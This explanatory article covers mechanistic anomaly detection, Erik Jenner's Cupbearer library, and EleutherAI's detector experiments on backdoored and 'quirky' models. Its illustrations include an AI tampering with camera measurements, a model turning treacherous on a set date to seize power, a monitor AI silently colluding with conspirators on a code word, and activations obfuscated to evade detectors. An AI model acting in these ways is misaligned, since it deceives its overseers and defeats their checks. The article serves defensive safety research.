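# Erik Jenner's Cupbearer library and empirical research on mechanistic anomaly detection

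## How eliciting latent knowledge led to mechanistic anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is an approach to AI safety in which a detector flags an AI system's output if the system produced it by a different internal mechanism than it uses on a reference set of cases where people trust its behaviour. Nobody has to understand the mechanisms being compared. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano that works mainly on theory. Erik Jenner, then a PhD student at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, studied it experimentally. In March 2023 he began Cupbearer, an open-source Python library for testing such detectors, and in April 2024 he published an introduction to MAD.

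ARC arrived at MAD while trying to solve another problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Most of MAD's difficulties were already present in ELK.

### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagined a building called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond with machinery so complicated that an AI system has to operate it for the owner. The system relies on a predictor, a model that takes in camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and outputs the footage the camera would record afterwards. People judge which predicted footage looks good, and the system searches for actions that lead to such footage.

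The owner cares about the diamond, but the search evaluates only the predicted footage. One sequence of actions might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it on a screen in front of the camera. Its predicted footage would look exactly as good as that of a sequence that actually protects the diamond. This is measurement tampering, where the measurements look fine even though the thing being measured is not. More cameras would help for a while, but "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" seeks an approach whose safety doesn't depend on adding sensors faster than a powerful system can find ways around them.

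A predictor that correctly forecasts the footage from a tampered camera must somewhere represent that the camera has been tampered with. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents as true, even where humans cannot check. The obvious method is to add a second output to the predictor, called a "reporter", and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" on easy cases where people know the answer.

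Two different reporters would do well in that training. The honest one, called the direct translator, reads the answer off the predictor's own representation of the room. The other, called the human simulator, works out what a person watching the footage would believe and outputs that. On the easy cases the person is right, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss. (If the human labellers make mistakes, the simulator has the lower loss because it copies the mistakes.) The two reporters give different answers only when tampering is good enough to fool people, which is the case the reporter was meant to handle.

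Near the end of their report, Christiano and colleagues sketched the approach they were probably most excited about. A direct translator's answers are consistent with one another because the predictor contains some structure that matches the real relations between objects, while a human simulator's are consistent because it searches for a story that fits the observations. These seem to be different reasons, so a method that could trace them might distinguish the translator from the simulator. Christiano and colleagues conceded that the proposal was vague and that they could not say what a "reason" was.

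### Asking whether the usual explanation still holds

By November 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had shifted almost entirely to this approach, and Christiano set out the new version in its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. He starts from a set of clean cases, in which the diamond appears on camera and really is there. To predict that the diamond will appear, the model has to predict millions of pixels in the right arrangement, consistent across cameras and stable from one frame to the next. Something in the model's weights must account for this regularity. For a model with a detailed picture of physics, that account, π, might be that cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms. When the model again predicts a visible diamond on a new input, the question is whether π accounts for that prediction too.

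In Christiano's example, a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The image stays the same, but now it does so because the robber built an object that reflects light in the same way. Christiano argues that even an atom-for-atom replica would break the normal explanation. The arrangement of atoms normally persists because small disturbances do not dislodge it, whereas here a huge disturbance happened to leave everything in place. If a thief could somehow act so that the diamond kept appearing for entirely the normal reason, it is tempting to say that the thief had not stolen it.

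The abstract version of the problem starts with a real-valued function f, which combines the AI model with some property of its output, such as how strongly the model predicts a safe-looking diamond. On a training set D, f varies around its average. Given a new input x*, the task is to determine how much of the gap between f(x*) and that average comes from the same causes that make f vary on D, and how much comes from something new.

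Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, whereas mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual processing inside the model. A model may process a strange input in a routine way. Mark Xu, who developed the proposal with Christiano, gave an example in a 2023 podcast interview with Daniel Filan: a model that has learned to add two numbers meets numbers larger than any in its training data and adds them with the same algorithm. Conversely, an innocuous-looking input can activate a part of the model that is normally inactive.

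This approach depends on a notion of "explanation" that nobody had made precise. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed the heuristic argument as a candidate, meaning reasoning that falls short of proof and stays open to revision. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from the habit of treating quantities as unrelated until someone points out a relation. To estimate the average of A × B, one multiplies the average of A by the average of B. If someone then notes that A and B tend to rise together, one adds their covariance and gets the right answer. Applied to a neural network, the procedure would pass averages through the layers and correct them wherever an argument identifies a correlation that matters. The list of corrections is then the explanation of what the network does. The paper's main open problem is whether any estimator can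 accept the intuitively valid arguments of this kind without also accepting spurious ones. Even with a definition, finding the explanation for a real model might be infeasible, and ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* addresses the further question in its title. Xu told Filan that the most likely outcome was that the programme would yield nothing.

### The worst-case test

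A real model will predict a safe diamond for many reasons, and a few of them may be bad ones that occasionally occur even in the clean data. Because nobody knows which reasons are bad, the appendix to the Alignment Research Center's post proposes assuming the worst. The method sets a tolerance ε larger than the share of clean cases that could involve bad reasons. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the clean cases is then "plausibly good", meaning that it might be the full list of legitimate reasons. The method flags a new input if any plausibly good set fails to explain the model's prediction.

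For example, suppose three separate reasons account for 60%, 39.5% and 0.5% of the clean cases, and ε is 1%, so a plausibly good set must cover at least 99%. The only sets that qualify are the first two reasons together (99.5%) and all three (100%).

- If the 0.5% reason produces the new prediction, the detector flags it. The other two reasons already cover 99.5% of the clean cases, and they do nothing to explain this one.
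- If the 39.5% reason produces it, the input passes. Without that reason the rest add up to 60.5%, far short of 99%, so every plausibly good set includes it.

When the reasons are separate like this, the test flags an input if the reason behind it accounts for no more than ε of the clean cases. The search over sets matters when several reasons contribute to the same prediction.

The threshold can also make the test flag harmless inputs. If 200 harmless reasons each account for 0.5% of the clean cases, any 199 of them still cover 99.5%. Any one reason can therefore be dropped, and the detector flags every input, including inputs drawn from the clean data. Christiano makes the same point with a billion equally important kinds of object permanence and a tolerance of one in a billion. He considered this failure mild and manageable. One remedy is to lower ε, and 0.4% would be low enough in the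 example with 200 reasons. But ε has to stay above the rate of tampering in the clean data, so how far it can be lowered depends on how well the data were cleaned. The other remedy is to have the AI choose plans so that the reasons for its success occur about as often as they did in training.

Choosing a set of reasons also has to resemble picking terms out of a sum. Otherwise, one could define a "reason" by sorting individual cases into good and bad at will, and the test would place no real constraint on any given input.

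### When a good defence looks abnormal

Christiano considered another kind of false alarm much more serious. Suppose nobody tried to rob the vault during training, but later somebody does, and the AI stops the robber with a clever defence it has never used before. The diamond is then safe for a new reason. A detector that can tell tampering from normal operation may also tell this defence from normal operation, and so flag both. That may be tolerable for some purposes, since people could review whatever gets flagged. It is not tolerable for ELK, which aimed to make use of plans that people could not have come up with.

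Xu describes the goal as having the diamond appear on camera for the normal reason but be in the vault for any reason. This looks hopeless with a single sensor, because every step leading to the reading is part of one causal chain and nothing marks which step represents the diamond being safe. With two sensors, a method can target the point where their causal histories meet.

In his conversation with Filan, Xu supposed that the diamond is present half the time and that a camera and a scale each detect it. If the two readings were independent, both would be positive a quarter of the time. But both are positive half the time, because the same diamond sets off both. Any explanation that covers 99.9% of the variation in the clean data has to include that common cause. It can leave out cases where separate faults trigger the camera and the scale at the same time, because that hardly ever happens.

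The detector now flags a new input if it can find a set of mechanisms that explains the clean data and explains each sensor's reading on that input separately, but does not imply that the two readings occur together. It flags tampering because one fault can explain the camera's reading and another the scale's, and explaining the clean data never required a link between them. The clever defence passes because no such set exists. Any set that explains either reading must include the defence that kept the diamond safe, and to explain the clean data it must also include the step from a safe diamond to both sensors' readings, so it implies that the readings occur together.

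Xu illustrated the problem with five levers that each cost a dollar to flip. Flipping the first three builds a wall that stops the robber, while the fourth and fifth each turn on one of the two sensors. A planner that considers only the sensors will spend two dollars to turn them on rather than three to build the wall.

If an explanation implies that the camera shows a diamond and that the scale registers one, it trivially follows that both do, so the two-sensor idea seems to require keeping the explanation from making that deduction. Xu agreed that this sounds absurd, but the hope is that heuristic arguments track correlations separately and do not force the deduction. Another difficulty, raised by Filan, is that an AI that is good at getting what it wants supplies its own common cause, since "the AI wanted both sensors to show a diamond" explains both readings. Xu answered that mechanisms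 would have to be more detailed than that, down to how each sensor was manipulated, but said he found this part confusing. ARC said it had mostly set the two-sensor idea aside until it knew how its explanations would work.

### Jenner's version

In *A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection*, Jenner (2024) reaches the same idea without relying on heuristic arguments. He starts from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain in human terms what the parts of a neural network compute. A very simple vault predictor might first infer one of three states (the diamond is safe; it is gone but a screen hides the fact; it is gone and there is no screen) and then compute the picture the camera would record. The safe state and the screened state lead to the same picture.

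Now suppose researchers study this network only on inputs they are sure involve no tampering. They learn what the parts in use on those inputs do. They can see that other parts exist, but don't work out what those do because they never seem to matter. The result is a partial explanation in the form of a graph, which accounts for the value at each node using the values at the nodes feeding into it. This explanation holds all the way to the output on a clean input, but fails somewhere on an input with a hidden theft, because a part outside the graph has affected the result.

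That check did not use the researchers' knowledge of what the nodes meant, so the detector would work just as well if the labels "diamond safe" and "camera image" were removed from the graph. Jenner argues on this basis that MAD may be easier than interpretability, since it requires knowing which parts of the network are responsible for its behavior on clean inputs, but not what those parts do. MAD can also use candidate "explanations" that would not help a human reader, including purely statistical ones.

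Jenner acknowledges how much less ambitious this goal is. The detector flags outputs as they appear but does not stop the system from being bad in the first place. It also flags outputs produced for unusual reasons, many of which will be harmless. The approach does require that every seriously bad output be produced for an unusual reason.

*Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, a companion essay that Jenner wrote in 2024 with Viktor Rehnberg and Oliver Daniels-Koch, defines the task in a form suited to experiments. The task involves a function, in practice a neural network; a distribution of trusted inputs, on which the network's behaviour is assumed to be normal; and a distribution of untrusted inputs, which may be normal or anomalous. Whoever builds the detector has the network and a sample of trusted inputs, and may also have untrusted inputs, but without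 labels for which are anomalous. With labels, the task would be ordinary supervised learning. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that later ran its own experiments, calls a detector online if it is fitted to trusted data alone and offline if it also uses the unlabelled test data.

The essay does not define an anomalous mechanism. It says that there is no generally accepted definition and that finding one may be the biggest part of the problem. In the meantime, researchers build test cases where everyone would agree that the mechanism differs. Most detectors look for the difference in the network's activations, the numbers it computes in its internal layers for a given input. EleutherAI's paper *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) explicitly states the underlying assumption that anomalous examples should produce network behaviour that is a statistical outlier relative to normal behaviour.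 This claim is narrower than Christiano's and could be false even if his is true.

Detectors are easy to score in a test case because the experimenters know which inputs are anomalous. The detector gives each input an anomaly score, with higher scores for more unusual inputs. The standard summary is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a random anomalous input scores higher than a random normal one. If three normal inputs score 1, 2 and 4, and two anomalous ones score 3 and 5, the anomalous input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance performance is 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. The AUROC does not depend on the alarm threshold, so it does not show how many false alarms an operator would face, which matters a lot when anomalies are very rare.

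### Tampering and the treacherous turn

Jenner has two main uses in mind, the first of which is catching measurement tampering. His example is a company staffed entirely by AI systems, whose human owner has it audited. The first step is to add an output to the AI that predicts the auditor's verdict. The next is to collect a small set of closely monitored cases in which nobody tried to fool the auditor. In those cases, a favourable verdict is the result of the company doing nothing too bad. If the AI later doctors the documents, a favourable verdict depends partly on the auditor failing to notice, which played no role in the trusted cases. The detector therefore flags the case, and the owner pays for a deeper audit than she could usually afford.

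The second use is catching a treacherous turn, in which a model behaves well until it is in a position to seize power. Christiano had already argued that a detector might catch this, and Xu's conversation with Filan gives a clear example. A model checks each day whether day 50 has arrived, and behaves well if it has not. Training stops at day 40. Any explanation of the model's good behaviour in training must include the fact that the check always found that day 50 had not arrived. On day 50 that explanation fails, so the detector can raise the alarm without anyone knowing what the model was about to do. Xu acknowledged that a harmless model might set off the same alarm the first time it sees a date in a new year.

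In Jenner's own example, AI systems monitor one another. A monitor reports the staged coups that its developers use to test it, but stays silent when it recognises a code word that only a real conspirator would know. Its silence in a real coup therefore has a different cause from its silence in the trusted cases, where it saw nothing wrong.

Jenner acknowledges that in the second use, if the model was scheming all along, the trusted data come from a scheming model. Scheming is then normal for the model, so the detector flags only the moment when the model acts on it. Jenner calls this scary and says that it could serve as the only defence only if one were highly confident in the method. The detector could also miss an attempted takeover. "The model is pursuing its own goals" explains the attempt and the good behaviour in training equally well, so under that explanation nothing anomalous has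 happened. To catch the attempt, the detector needs an explanation detailed enough to include the model's estimate of whether a takeover would succeed, which the definition of the task does not guarantee.

### What if the explanation is of a human simulator?

A reader of Jenner's introduction returned to the problem from 2021. Suppose the network has learned to predict what people would believe about the diamond, because that was easier to learn than tracking the diamond itself. Then the mechanism at work on the trusted data is this human simulator, and a search for the responsible circuit will find it. When tampering fools people, the same circuit produces the same answer in the same way, so there is no anomaly for the detector to flag. Someone who could read the circuit might notice that it was modelling human beliefs, but MAD's advantage was supposed to be that it didn't require that kind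 of reading.

Jenner agreed that this was an important difficulty and that he had glossed over it. He separated two situations. In the first, people can verify what happened if they spend enough effort, and the danger is rare, high-stakes failures. One can then try to build a trusted set so broad that flagging everything outside it is acceptable. Xu had given a rough estimate for the simplest case, in which new cases come from the same distribution as the trusted ones. With a million clean samples, a detector that flags every mechanism it has not seen before should raise false alarms at a rate of around one in a million, and more data would lower the rate further. The human-simulator objection is much weaker here, because people checked the trusted cases carefully and the detector does not have to extrapolate.

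In the second situation, the trusted cases are easy and the untrusted ones are too hard for anyone to check, so the detector must generalise from one to the other in the intended way. Jenner accepted that MAD needs something extra to do this, which might be interpretability or something like Christiano's two-sensor idea. Jenner regarded exclusion fine-tuning, a technique from Redwood Research's work on measurement tampering, as a practical implementation of the two-sensor idea. Methods like these rest on assumptions about which solutions neural networks tend to learn, and he said he was far from confident that they would work. He was also far from confident that interpretability would solve measurement tampering, but he argued for pursuing both approaches because one might work even if the other failed.

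## The Cupbearer library and its detection methods

Comparing detectors requires networks with known anomalies, sets of trusted inputs and a common way of scoring the results. Jenner wrote Cupbearer so that researchers would not have to rebuild these for every new detector. According to the *cupbearer* entry in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the repository dates from 21 March 2023. The library is named after the servant who tasted a king's wine to check for poison. A detector similarly checks a model's new inputs, although the analogy gets "a bit strained", according to the *cupbearer* README.

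### Who worked on it

Stuart Russell supervised Jenner's PhD at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Jenner also mentored junior researchers in MATS, a research training programme in AI safety. In his project description for one MATS stream, *Concept-Based Interpretability*, he wrote that explaining networks circuit by circuit was still far from practically useful. He wanted either to speed that work up a lot or to explore alternatives, including mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD). One application question for his stream was to describe a possible task for a MAD benchmark.

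Jenner's description of a later MATS stream, *AI Oversight + Control*, covers runtime monitoring more broadly, which uses a model's activations to catch bad behaviour as it happens. One question he proposed was whether detectors inspired by interpretability could beat simple baselines that ignore the network's structure. By then he had worked with about half a dozen mentees through MATS, CHAI internships and other routes.

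Viktor Rehnberg, later a co-author of the essay on research projects, worked on the benchmark from Sweden. In October 2023 he obtained about a year of computing time at Chalmers University of Technology from NAISS, Sweden's academic supercomputing infrastructure. In his abstract in NAISS's *Machine Learning Safety* (2023), he links to the Cupbearer repository and says the project would at first mainly develop a MAD benchmark.

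Cupbearer has stayed a small research tool. In August 2025, Ecosyste.ms listed its repository as having 22 stars, 11 forks (copies that other people can develop separately) and no changes since 9 January 2025. Its MIT licence allows anyone to reuse the code, and EleutherAI ran its experiments using one of the forks.

### One interface for tasks and detectors

The library defines one interface for tasks and another for detectors. A task supplies the network and the data, and a detector supplies methods for fitting and scoring. Researchers can therefore try a new detector on existing tasks, or run existing detectors on a new task. According to the *cupbearer* README, the library also provides scripts for training and evaluating detectors, along with some ready-made tasks and detectors as baselines, though "currently not that many".

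The *cupbearer* page on the Python Package Index, which documents the early version 0.0.1, shows a complete run using MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The example also uses a backdoor, a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

1. A script trains a small neural network on MNIST with some poisoned images mixed in. In a poisoned image the top left pixel is white, and the network learns to classify any such image as a zero.
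2. A second script loads that network and fits a detector to it using clean images only. In the example, the detector measures Mahalanobis distance, roughly how far an input's activations lie from those of the clean images.
3. A third script gives the detector a mixture of clean and poisoned images and evaluates its anomaly scores. The usual summary is the AUROC.

The top left corner of an ordinary MNIST image is black, so a program that looked only at pixels could also find this trigger. A high AUROC here would show that the detector works, but not that it has detected a difference in mechanism. As a partial check, the documentation suggests using the same detector to score images with random noise added. Ideally, it should not flag them, because they look unusual but do not activate the backdoor.

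In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) followed the same sequence at EleutherAI with much larger networks. They ran trusted prompts through a fine-tuned language model, recorded its activations or other internal features, and fitted detectors to them. They then scored the test prompts and computed the AUROC.

### Looking for the circuit behind trusted behaviour

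Jenner's introduction, published on 4 April 2024, describes several kinds of detector that could be tried on such tasks. The one closest to his vault example searches for a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections, that accounts for the network's behaviour on trusted inputs. He proposes testing a candidate circuit with causal scrubbing, a technique from interpretability research. It replaces the activations of the parts of the network that supposedly do not matter with activations from other inputs. If those parts do not matter, the network should perform about as well as before.

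Suppose a network outputs a + b, where two separate parts compute a and b, and b is zero on every trusted input. A circuit containing only the first part passes the test, since replacing one zero with another changes nothing. If b is 5 on a new input, scrubbing replaces it with zero, so the output drops by 5 and the detector flags the input.

This works only if the circuit leaves out whatever produces the anomaly. The whole network also counts as a circuit that explains the trusted data perfectly, but a detector that used it would never flag anything. The search therefore has to be biased toward small circuits, though a circuit that is too small will leave out legitimate computations that are rare in the trusted data. Jenner acknowledges that it is unclear which circuits to search over and how to search them efficiently.

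### Fine-tuning on trusted data

A much simpler method comes from research on defending against backdoors. Researchers train the model a little further on trusted data and hope it forgets the backdoor. They can then compare its outputs before and after this fine-tuning, and treat an input as suspicious if the outputs differ. Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, used fine-tuning on trusted data as a baseline for detecting measurement tampering.

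The trigger never appears in the trusted data, so this training does not directly penalise the backdoor. The model may still forget the backdoor as a side effect of other changes to its weights, but Jenner notes that this does not always happen. The method makes even less sense for a treacherous turn, where the trusted data are just the normal training data. The model already performs well on those data, so further training on them should change it little.

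### Measuring distance in activation space

The largest family of detectors treats activations as points in a high-dimensional space and looks for points far from the trusted ones. This approach relies on the assumption that an unusual mechanism produces such outlying activations. Jenner reads the name of the field as "[mechanistic anomaly] detection", so the anomaly has to be mechanistic but the detection method does not. He calls methods that ignore the network's structure "arguably" rather unprincipled, but expects them to be strong baselines.

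The simplest version fits a Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, to the trusted activations. It needs their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the activations vary in each direction and how they vary together. The anomaly score of a new activation vector h is its Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

D(h) = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

When the coordinates are uncorrelated, this amounts to dividing each coordinate's deviation from the mean by its standard deviation and taking the length of the resulting vector. Suppose a layer has two activations with trusted mean (0, 0) and variances 4 and 0.25, so the standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at Euclidean distance 2 from the mean, but (2, 0) is one standard deviation away and scores 1, while (0, 2) is four standard deviations away and scores 4. The second point scores higher because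 the second activation varies much less on trusted inputs.

Some software uses a variant of the Mahalanobis method for classifiers. For example, pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.mahalanobis* computes a separate centre for each class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes.

A Gaussian can be a poor description of the trusted data. Suppose trusted activations form two tight clusters along a line, one at −5 and the other at +5. Their mean is 0, so a new input at 0 gets the lowest possible anomaly score even though no trusted input is near it. One alternative that Johnston and colleagues tried is the local outlier factor, which compares the density of points around an input with the density around its neighbours. Another is a normalizing flow, a neural network that learns to transform the activations into a distribution with a simple formula.

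The formula also needs enough trusted inputs, because it uses the inverse of Σ. If there are fewer trusted inputs than activations, the estimated Σ has zero variance in some directions and no inverse exists. For one of their other scores, Johnston and colleagues dealt with this by keeping only the directions in which the trusted data varied. This makes the calculation possible, but it ignores any deviation in the other directions, where a new mechanism might show up.

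Another way to model normal activations is with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. After training on trusted activations, it should reconstruct similar ones well, so a large reconstruction error suggests an anomaly. This assumes that training on trusted data does not also teach the autoencoder to reconstruct anomalous data well.

The two-activation example shows how this can fail. A linear autoencoder that must compress each point to a single number does best by keeping the first coordinate, which varies most, and replacing the second with its average of zero. It reconstructs (0, 2) as (0, 0), an error of 2 that marks the point as unusual. But it reconstructs (20, 0) perfectly, although that point is ten standard deviations from the mean, because it has learned which directions trusted activations lie along but not how far they normally extend.

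All of these detectors would fail on a model whose activations look normal while it behaves abnormally. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* criticises methods that analyse a model's latent space (its internal representations) as vulnerable to this kind of obfuscation.

### The quantum entropy score

Mahalanobis distance gives a deviation of three standard deviations the same weight in every direction. The quantum entropy score can improve on this by using a batch of unlabelled test data. It gives more weight to deviations in directions where the test activations vary much more than the trusted ones, because something new is probably happening there. EleutherAI credits Jenner with the version used for MAD, and in *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* it also thanks him for ideas and code.

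The score comes from *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021), a paper on removing poisoned examples from a training set. The method first whitens the data, shifting and rescaling them so that clean data have mean zero, variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. In the earlier example, whitening divides the first coordinate by 2 and the second by 0.5, which turns (2, 0) into (1, 0) and (0, 2) into (0, 4). Ordinary length after whitening equals Mahalanobis distance before it.

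For a whitened point h, the score is:

score(h) = hᵀQh / Tr(Q), where Q = exp[α(S − I) / (‖S‖ − 1)]

S is the average of hhᵀ over all the examined points, and measures how far they spread from the clean mean in each direction. If the points were distributed like clean data, S would be close to the identity matrix I, so S − I is the excess spread. ‖S‖ is the largest spread in any direction, and dividing by ‖S‖ − 1 rescales the excess so that its largest value is 1. The matrix exponential then turns the excess in each direction into a weight. Dividing by Tr(Q), the sum of Q's diagonal entries, makes the weights add up to 1.

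Suppose half the test inputs are normal and look like trusted data after whitening. The other half have the same spread but are shifted two units along the first direction. The average squared value in that direction is then 1 + ½ × 2² = 3, while in the second direction it is still 1. The rescaled excess is 1 in the first direction and 0 in the second. With α = 4, the value Hayase and colleagues used, the unnormalised weights are e⁴ ≈ 54.6 and e⁰ = 1.

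The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) both have Mahalanobis distance 3, so a Mahalanobis detector gives them the same score. Their quantum entropy scores are 9 × 54.6/55.6 ≈ 8.84 and 9 × 1/55.6 ≈ 0.16. The first point scores about 55 times as high because it deviates in the direction where the test data have spread out.

The parameter α controls how strongly the score favours such directions. At α = 0, every direction has the same weight, and the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by the number of dimensions. As α goes to infinity, only the direction with the largest spread counts. Hayase and colleagues found that either extreme could fail. They poisoned CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, by adding images whose trigger was a single altered pixel. In some attacks they split the poisoned images into groups with different trigger pixels, which makes the poison harder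 to find. They then removed the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as they had poisoned, and counted the poisoned images that remained.

| Attack | Left at α = 0 | Left at α = 4 | Left using only the top direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger pixel, 500 poisoned images | 3 | 0 | 118 |
| Two trigger pixels, 250 poisoned images | 69 | 30 | 97 |
| Three trigger pixels, 62 poisoned images | 22 | 5 | 5 |

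The intermediate value did at least as well as both extremes in all three attacks, though it missed 30 of the 250 poisoned images in the second.

In that work, the defender had no data known to be clean, and only a small fraction of the examples were poisoned. Hayase and colleagues therefore had to estimate the clean mean and covariance with robust statistics, which tolerate some contamination. Johnston and colleagues point out that in MAD experiments like theirs, by contrast, a trusted dataset is available and anomalies are common in the test data. They could therefore whiten directly with the trusted data's covariance.

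The second change strongly affects how well the score can work. In the example above, half the test inputs were anomalous, and the average squared value in the first direction rose from 1 to 3. If only one input in a thousand were anomalous, with the same shift of two units, the average would rise to 1.004, and random variation in the sample could easily hide that increase. A harmless change can also raise the score. If the test questions are harder than the trusted questions, normal activations may also spread out in a new direction, and the score will give that direction extra weight.

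Johnston and colleagues tried two other ways to use unlabelled test data. The first fits one Gaussian to the trusted data and another to the test data, then compares how probable an input is under each. The second starts from those two Gaussians and alternates between estimating how likely each test input is to belong to each one and refitting them, until the estimates stop changing.

All these offline scores need a batch of test data that already contains anomalies, so they suit a developer who is willing to let some failures through and catch more over time. Johnston and colleagues compare the online setting to the harder problem of catching a high-stakes failure the first time it happens. EleutherAI adds that offline detection is probably easier when there are only a few kinds of anomaly, because the batch then contains many examples of each. If every anomaly is of a new kind, collecting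 more may not help.

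## What the comparisons of detectors found

EleutherAI's experiments with Cupbearer built on a set of models designed for research on eliciting latent knowledge. For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned eight open language models on each of twelve sets of two-choice questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it contained "Bob". In the addition questions, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. In natural language inference (NLI), where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, Bob's answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never". Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, so the output doesn't always reveal which method the model used.

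The detector had to tell Bob's questions from Alice's after seeing only Alice's. Mallen and colleagues trained a linear classifier, or probe, on each layer's activations, using the easiest quarter of Alice's questions. They combined the probes' outputs into one vector per question and scored new questions by Mahalanobis distance. They tested the detector on the hardest quarter of the questions, because in practice people may only be able to check the easy ones.

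Detectors using the two best kinds of probe averaged an AUROC of 0.95 over eleven datasets. One of these detectors scored at least 0.99 on eight of them and between 0.79 and 0.88 on the other three, where the models had barely learned to treat Bob differently. Mallen and colleagues left out the twelfth dataset, on city populations, because every easy question in it had the same answer.

### The problem with two names

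Every trusted prompt in that test contained "Alice", so a detector could do very well by detecting that the name was missing, without using any information about how the model reached its answer. Johnston and colleagues found that probes on the activations did detect the name.

They replaced the two names with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" ones. The language model saw all 32 during fine-tuning, but the detector's trusted data contained only four of the Alice-like names, on easy questions. The test used hard questions with the other twelve names of each kind. The detector had to flag the Bob-like questions but let the normal, Alice-like ones pass, even though those were harder than the trusted questions and used names absent from the trusted data.

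The extra names made the task harder. For a Mahalanobis detector on the activations of Mistral 7B, a small open language model, they lowered the AUROC or did not improve it on every dataset except modular addition. EleutherAI reported in its 2024 research update that the original probe-based detector also did significantly worse, which was surprising because a good probe for the answer should ignore the name.

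### Using a component's effect on the answer

EleutherAI also tried features that describe how the activations affect the output. It reasoned that when Alice and Bob would answer differently, some change inside the model might switch its answer from Bob's to Alice's. Each component's importance might then differ between the two modes, even if the activations looked similar.

Suppose an attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, outputs the vector a. Let S be the model's score for "Yes" minus its score for "No". To measure the head's importance directly, one would replace a with some other value a′, such as the head's average output, and run the rest of the network again. Doing this for every head is slow, so attribution patching estimates the change from a gradient:

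ΔS ≈ (a′ − a)ᵀ ∂S/∂a

If a is (2, 1), its average is (1, 1) and the gradient is (3, −1), the estimated change is (−1) × 3 + 0 × (−1) = −3. Replacing the head's output with its average would move the model about three units towards "No". This linear approximation can be poor when a is far from its average. The estimates for all the heads in a layer form a vector, which a detector can score by Mahalanobis distance or with the local outlier factor, as it does with activations.

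Probe shift extends this idea. EleutherAI trained a probe at an intermediate layer to predict the network's output, then compared an intervention's estimated effect on the probe's prediction with its effect on the output. A difference could mean that later layers are using the information in an unusual way.

In a related experiment, EleutherAI traced effects along individual connections between components. Using pairs of prompts that differed only in the name, it estimated the effect of replacing one component's output with its counterpart from the other prompt, counting only the effect that passed through a chosen later component. On several datasets, a connection between feed-forward layers 30 and 31 seemed to play a large role in switching between Alice's and Bob's behaviour. This method cannot serve as a detector because it needs known examples of the anomaly. The result did support the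 idea that a particular part of the network is involved in the switch, but the attention-head features could not have isolated that part.

EleutherAI also tried features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE represents a model's activations as a combination of a few active features from a large set, and EleutherAI hoped that Alice's and Bob's methods would activate different ones. One score counted the features that were active on a test question but never on the trusted data. The SAEs were trained on the base model, before the quirky fine-tuning, so they may have had no feature for whatever the fine-tuning added.

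### The scores

Johnston and colleagues tested detectors on Mistral 7B and on Llama 3.1 8B, a more capable model from Meta. The table gives AUROCs for two detectors, quantum entropy (an offline score) and the local outlier factor (LOF, an online score). Both use plain activations and combine their scores across layers.

| Dataset | Quantum entropy, Mistral | Quantum entropy, Llama | LOF, Mistral | LOF, Llama |
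|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.919 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | – | 1.000 | – | 0.915 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 1.000 | 0.622 | 0.846 | 0.583 |
| Population of a city | 1.000 | 0.538 | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment of a review | 0.975 | 0.789 | 0.658 | 0.488 |
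| NLI | 0.814 | 0.571 | 0.513 | 0.558 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.637 | 0.386 | 0.619 | 0.572 |
| Average | 0.936 | 0.791 | 0.846 | 0.762 |

Quantum entropy had the best average on both models. On Mistral, it helped most on sentiment and NLI, where the LOF did poorly. The best online average was 0.762 on Llama, from the LOF, and 0.852 on Mistral, from probe shift scored with the LOF. Attribution patching, also scored with the LOF, averaged 0.730 on Llama and 0.850 on Mistral, so it had no consistent advantage over activations.

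The exception was NLI on Mistral, where attribution patching with the LOF scored 0.957, compared with 0.513 for activations with the LOF and 0.814 for quantum entropy on activations. This is evidence that a component's effect on the answer can reveal something its activations do not, but it comes from one dataset and one model. On Mistral's sentiment questions, the same attribution detector scored 0.432, below chance. EleutherAI also combined attribution with activations, which on average did no better than activations alone.

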